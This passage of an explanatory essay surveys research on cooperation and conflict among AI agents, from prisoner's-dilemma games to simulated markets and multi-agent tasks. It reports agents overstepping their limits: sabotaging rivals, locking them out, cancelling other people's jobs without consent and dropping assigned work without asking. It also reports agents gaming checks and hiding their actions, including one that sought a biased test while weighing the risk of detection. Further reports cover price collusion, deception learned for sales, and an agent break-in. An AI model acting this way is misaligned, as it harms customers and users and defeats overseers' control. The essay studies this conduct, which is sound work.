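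A peaceful outcome could also mean that humanity permanently loses control of its future, which is one of the things that people worried about AI most want to prevent. This would happen if AI domesticated people and looked after them, as we look after Bengal cats. Brennan-Marquez suggests that AI might do this, and doesn't consider it a catastrophe.

The journalist Robert Wright finds a pattern of growing cooperation in history. In *Robert Wright's New Book, The God Test, Launches Today*, a June 2026 interview with the podcast host Liron Shapira, he described how cells formed organisms, organisms formed societies, and human societies grew from bands of hunter-gatherers into chiefdoms and states. Technology drove much of the later growth by letting people gain from cooperating over greater distances. To make deals with distant strangers and rivals, people had to learn to understand the other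 side's point of view. Wright counts this as moral progress even when people do it out of self-interest.

Shapira objected that cooperation may have grown because of the limits of human biology. People have to sleep and sometimes fall ill, so nobody can run the world without help. A machine that could copy itself might not need others in the same way, so the growth of cooperation might not continue among such machines.

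Wright replied that technology already lets small groups of people exert great power, and he doesn't rely on history to keep us safe. He put the chance of human extinction within a century at 4% or 5%, and called it "disturbingly likely" that life would become dystopian within about eight years. Like Sutton, he puts his hopes in cooperation, but he also wants AI development to slow down, which Sutton does not. He thinks people will have to become a more cohesive global community to handle AI well, but he doesn't predict that they will do so in time.

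## How AI agents behave when they compete or share resources

Wright and Shapira were arguing about machines that nobody has built yet, but AI agents already share budgets, calendars and computers. For about a decade, researchers have put AI agents in situations where one can gain at another's expense.

In an early example from Google DeepMind, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) described two games that simple agents learned by trial and error. In one of them, Gathering, two agents collected apples, and each could fire a beam that earned no direct reward but temporarily removed the other from the game. The agents left each other alone when apples were plentiful but learned to fire more often when apples were scarce, because removing a rival left more for them. Agents with larger neural networks, which could carry out more complex strategies, fired more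 at every level of scarcity.

In the other game, Wolfpack, agents hunted prey and had to coordinate closely to hunt together, and the larger networks cooperated more. A plausible explanation is that it took skill to attack well in Gathering and to cooperate well in Wolfpack. Each agent learned from its own rewards, without anyone selecting which agents to copy, and greater capability strengthened whichever behaviour the game rewarded.

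### Does reasoning make language models selfish?

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested language models in a public goods game. Each of four players either keeps some points or gives them to a common pool, which doubles and is then split equally. Giving 100 points returns only 50 to the giver, so a player always does better by keeping them, even though all four would double their points if they all gave.

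When OpenAI's GPT-4o answered straight away, it gave its points in 96 of 100 trials. When it first worked through fifteen steps of reasoning, it gave them in only 33. Li and Shirado then compared models from four companies with versions that reason at length before answering. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated:

| Models, without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
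|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every row of the table, but by very different amounts. Claude nearly always cooperated even when it reasoned, while DeepSeek's model rarely cooperated even without reasoning. How a company trains its models seems to matter at least as much as whether they reason.

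Each of these games lasted one round, so defecting earned the most points. In a ten-round version, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than GPT-4o agents by exploiting their cooperation, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. As with Muir's hens, the outcome depends on whether one selects individuals or groups. Copying the top scorer in each mixed group would favour o1, while copying the top-scoring group would favour GPT-4o.

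Human groups often sustain cooperation by punishing cheats. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave AI models the same option in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a pool, which grew by 60% before its members shared it. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward or fine one another.

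Agents running Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which isn't a reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in a similar experiment. Agents running OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. Although they kept more for themselves, they earned less, about 40 tokens a round compared with 47 for the Llama agents.

"Corrupted" describes o1-mini better than it describes reasoning models in general. Another reasoning model, o3-mini on its medium setting, kept contributing about 11 tokens and almost never free-rode. Two others completed only one run each. The cooperative models also kept order differently from people, who handed out more fines than rewards. Llama handed out about six fines for every hundred rewards. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether this kind of cooperation would be stable over the long term.

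### Newer models under different rules

By 2026, whether a recent model used reasoning no longer predicted whether it would cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. In one-shot games, all the recent models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models wrote.

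Since the instructions asked for points, defection here is evidence of competence rather than ill will. Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in four ways:

- **Repetition.** After each round, there was an 80% chance that the same players would meet again.
- **Reputation.** Players met new partners each round and could see how those partners had behaved before.
- **Mediation.** Players could let a program choose for them. Everyone could read its plan, which might be to cooperate only if all the players had handed over their decisions.
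- **Contracts.** Players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

A contract can remove the prisoner's dilemma. In one version of the game, mutual cooperation earns each player 2, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If both players agree that a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

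Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models scored best. The figures below average the four dilemmas, with 0% meaning that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates fully:

| Rule | Gain achieved with all six models equally common | Gain achieved after selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
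| Reputation | 23–32% | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selection eliminated the more cooperative models in the one-shot games, but favoured models that cooperated with one another under repetition, mediation and contracts. This is strong evidence that competition has no fixed tendency to produce either ruthless or cooperative AI. But mediation and contracts work only if someone enforces them, and Fearon's gunslingers had no enforcer. Repetition can work without one, provided that partners can retaliate.

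Reputation was surprisingly ineffective at encouraging cooperation. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with newcomers with no record. That is a bad sign for markets where agents mostly deal with strangers.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play twenty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% of the time with extortionate ones.

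The models resisted, unlike the ideal victims that Press and Dyson described. This probably lost them points, because these partners' strategies never changed.

The models behaved differently in the last round with generous partners. GPT-5.2 always defected, which is the optimal choice in game theory when nobody can retaliate. Claude always cooperated. Gemini did too if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise its choice depended partly on the partner's facial expression. De Melo and colleagues point out that someone who knew which model an agent was running could choose when to betray it.

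### Evolving populations of agents

A few researchers have let successful agents pass on their strategies. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used groups of twelve agents that took turns giving resources to one another, with each recipient getting double the amount given. No two agents met twice, but givers could see how a recipient had recently treated others. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. The agents' prompt stated that survival depended on wealth.

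Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous on average, GPT-4o agents became less generous and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little. The Claude agents cooperated successfully in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away at least 50% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society that starts below some threshold of generosity is bound to end in mutual defection.

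The results don't prove that selection changed the agents' generosity. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The way each model rewrites strategies could therefore have raised or lowered generosity even if the survivors had been chosen at random.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had each of four newer models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament. In simulated populations of twelve, higher-scoring attitudes spread until only one was left. Starting from equal numbers, the aggressive attitude took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt. If payoffs had made no difference, it would have taken over in 33%.

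Cooperation did worse when eight of the twelve players started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves went wrong at random. Aggression then won between 52% and 77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance for an attitude that starts with eight of the twelve places. These conditions mostly removed cooperation's advantage, and in some cases gave aggression a modest one.

The models also became better at aggression when the prompt asked them to criticise and improve their own strategies. With eight aggressive players and no noise, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies won 12% of runs before this revision and 59% after it. Because the prompts assigned the attitudes, the tournament measures how well a model can play aggressively, not whether it would choose to. Zúñiga Bolívar also notes a contrary result from the researchers who devised the method. When they simulated hundreds of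 agents that learned from one another, newer models made outcomes worse for the group.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of selection. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved difficult multiplication and subtraction problems for money. They differed only in their written instructions. When an agent ran out of money, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a profitable agent's instructions. The agents never learned how the market paid them, or that they could go bankrupt.

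In one market, agents paid heavy fines for wrong answers and nothing for the text they wrote. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In another market, agents earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and paid 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote. The average agent initially wrote about 309 tokens a round, losing about 209 units each time, which would use up its starting balance of 1,000 within five rounds. Agents that showed less of their working lasted longer, and accuracy fell to 10%.

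Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy rose, though not by a statistically significant amount, so rewording the instructions can't explain the collapse. Accuracy fell in the market because it depended on agents writing out their working, which the market made expensive.

Getting a sum wrong isn't malicious, and real customers would eventually notice that 90% of their answers were wrong. The market better models services whose quality customers can't check. There, agents could get worse at protecting people simply because protection takes time.

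### Winning customers, votes and attention

Competition can also change a model through training, without any population of rivals. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to succeed with simulated audiences. The audiences' approval decided which behaviour the training reinforced:

| Goal | Gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
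| Votes | 4.9% | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media engagement | 7.5% | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and encouragement of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

These changes appeared even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. A large percentage increase can still leave a behaviour rare. If 2% of posts had contained disinformation, an increase of 188.6% would bring that to just under 6%. Even so, the models became much less honest in exchange for small gains, and a company that looked only at its sales figures would see an improvement.

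Simulated audiences may be easier to fool than people, or may like different things. They also could not sue, complain to a regulator or warn their friends a month later. The experiment therefore tests which behaviour wins immediate approval, and provides little evidence about whether deception would succeed over several years.

Some agents keep adapting after their developers release them. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes two ways this can undo their training. An agent may try breaking a rule, get a higher reward and do it again, or it may see other agents benefit from breaking the rule and copy them. In the experiments, models that started out well behaved drifted towards bad behaviour, and current reinforcement learning methods gave only limited protection.

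Rivals can also harm customers by ceasing to compete. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't, they watched the public listings and matched one another's prices to the penny. In both cases, the agents cooperated successfully in a repeated game at the customers' expense.

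### A fight over one program

Anthropic also studied a conflict it had first noticed in real use. Three copies of a model were each assigned to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others. Only one version could run at a time, which made sharing difficult. Anthropic ran the four-hour experiment 120 times with each of several Claude models.

All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, locked one another out of the computer and disguised what they were doing. Each was following an ordinary instruction, with no order to fight, and treated its rivals as obstacles.

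How the fight ended depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. The agents that made peace typically realised that the others were also following orders, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide.

Anthropic interprets this cautiously, although it looks like good evidence that intelligence reduces conflict. Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, sometimes locked out their rivals before negotiating. More capable models could use force more quickly, and an agent that changes course after an attack can't always undo the damage.

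In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to keep whichever version of the program ran best. One agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and considered the risk of being caught doing so. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their assigned jobs. The agents settled the matter peacefully, but without asking the people who had assigned those jobs.

### Sharing a budget on behalf of different people

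Agents that work for different people may clash even when nobody gives them incompatible orders. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used five recent models and 77 scenarios to compare a single coordinator that served everybody with teams in which each agent served one person.

In one set of scenarios, between four and sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64%. Larger teams often did worse because most of their members did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

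Some models were more forceful. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without their agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, whereas Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced a better total result than other runs of the same scenario. With too little money for every job, somebody had to cut the less important ones, and the forceful agents at least did some cutting. But the people whose jobs disappeared had no say. (Another AI model judged whether an agent had permission, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its judgements against people's.)

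Other failures involved missed messages rather than selfishness. When agents arranged a shared meal or trip, one person made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. In over 90% of the completed bookings, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering only about half to two-thirds of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which Opus 5 teams had failed. The teams honoured the request in 73% of these cases when the ordering agent had to read its messages before paying, compared with 46% when they tried again without that requirement.

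Clear instructions worked even better at a simulated clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments for their patients. The success rate of Opus 5 agents rose from 71% to 95% when they were told to insist on a same-day visit, act on whatever they learned and finish the booking before ending the call. The coordinator, without those instructions, reached 84%. Much of the harm that agents do in groups may therefore be wasteful harm that is easy to prevent, provided someone can set rules for all the agents.

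### Teams in which nobody is responsible

Even agents with a shared goal can become less safe when they work together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost an average of at most $1,000 per patient.

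The agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, so the lowest possible average cost was $1,445 per patient.

A single agent did the whole job in some runs. In others, a manager divided it among eight programmers. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored on safety, both in this task and in a second one, where they built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation but attract readers:

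| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12–17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12–17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12–17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12–17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest gap in one task and the smallest in the other. A company couldn't use one agent's behaviour, or even the team's own results on different work, to predict how safe the team would be.

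Because the two targets conflicted, a lower safety score went with a lower cost, but the records of what the agents did suggest that the teams had not merely chosen a different balance. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it was missing sick patients, and to fix the problem if they did discover it. They tended to treat it as somebody else's job. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, though they explained the news results less well.

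Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it also happens among people who witness an emergency. Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did giving them a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change any agent's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

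None of these agents was competing with the others or gaining from the harm. Keeping each agent to its own task can make sense for that agent but still endanger the team, because the damage occurs in places that no agent's task requires it to check.

### Copies that all make the same choice

Identical copies of an agent can obstruct each other if they all act alike, even when they share a goal and Hamilton's rule suggests they should find it easy to help one another. Anthropic found that when many agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity and couldn't communicate, they flooded it with automatic requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once.

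Caution can fail in the same way. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents and people chose routes after receiving the same warning. The agents kept avoiding one road, even though it would have been quicker with all of them avoiding it. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than an hour per journey, but none of the agents did.

People seem to have done better partly because they differed from one another. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested this idea with groups of nine agents choosing between services. In some groups every agent's prompt contained the same number, while in others each agent's prompt contained a different one. Agents chose each service at about the same overall rate in both kinds of group, but the groups with different numbers left less capacity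 unused.

An economy that runs on millions of copies of a few models could therefore have shortages and sudden collapses even if no agent is greedy. A little randomness might prevent some of them more easily than teaching the agents to care about one another would.

### How far can we trust the games?

Only a few of these experiments tested selection, where successful agents leave more copies than unsuccessful ones. People wrote the rules for survival in all of them, and each population was small. They show that selection can push the same models towards cooperation or defection, and towards accuracy or carelessness, but they can't show which rules real markets will resemble.

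The evidence about intelligence is harder to interpret because newer models differ from older ones in training as well as ability. Working in a team on the sepsis program barely reduced Sonnet 4.6's safety but greatly reduced that of the more capable Mythos Preview. In the fight over the program, the Mythos models were much better than Sonnet 4.6 at making peace, so we couldn't have predicted either result from the other.

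None of the agents followed an optimal policy throughout, but in simple games we can work out the optimal choice. The newer models made that choice in one-shot dilemmas by defecting. They gave in to extortioners less than an optimal agent would, and Claude cooperated more than an optimal agent would in the last round with a generous partner. Behaviour in these games is therefore a poor guide to what a perfect optimiser would do.

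A language model also has no reason to pursue points in a game unless its instructions or training make it do so, and models have been trained on plenty of textbooks about the prisoner's dilemma. This is a serious problem for experiments meant to show what a model would do if something important were at stake, but it matters less for selection. The population of Pilgrim's agents changed even though the agents had no information that they could go bankrupt.

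Realistic tasks are probably a better guide to how individual agents will behave than games like the prisoner's dilemma, which give agents no opportunity to misuse a message board or break into another company's computers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that agents in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face used methods others had posted on a message board. METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how they were scored.

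A model's behaviour in a simple game can be a misleading guide to how it behaves elsewhere. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the prisoner's dilemma with a generous partner, it cooperated in the last round every time, even though it could have defected without risk of retaliation. But when three copies of it had to rewrite the same program in different languages, most of the runs ended by force or without a settlement.
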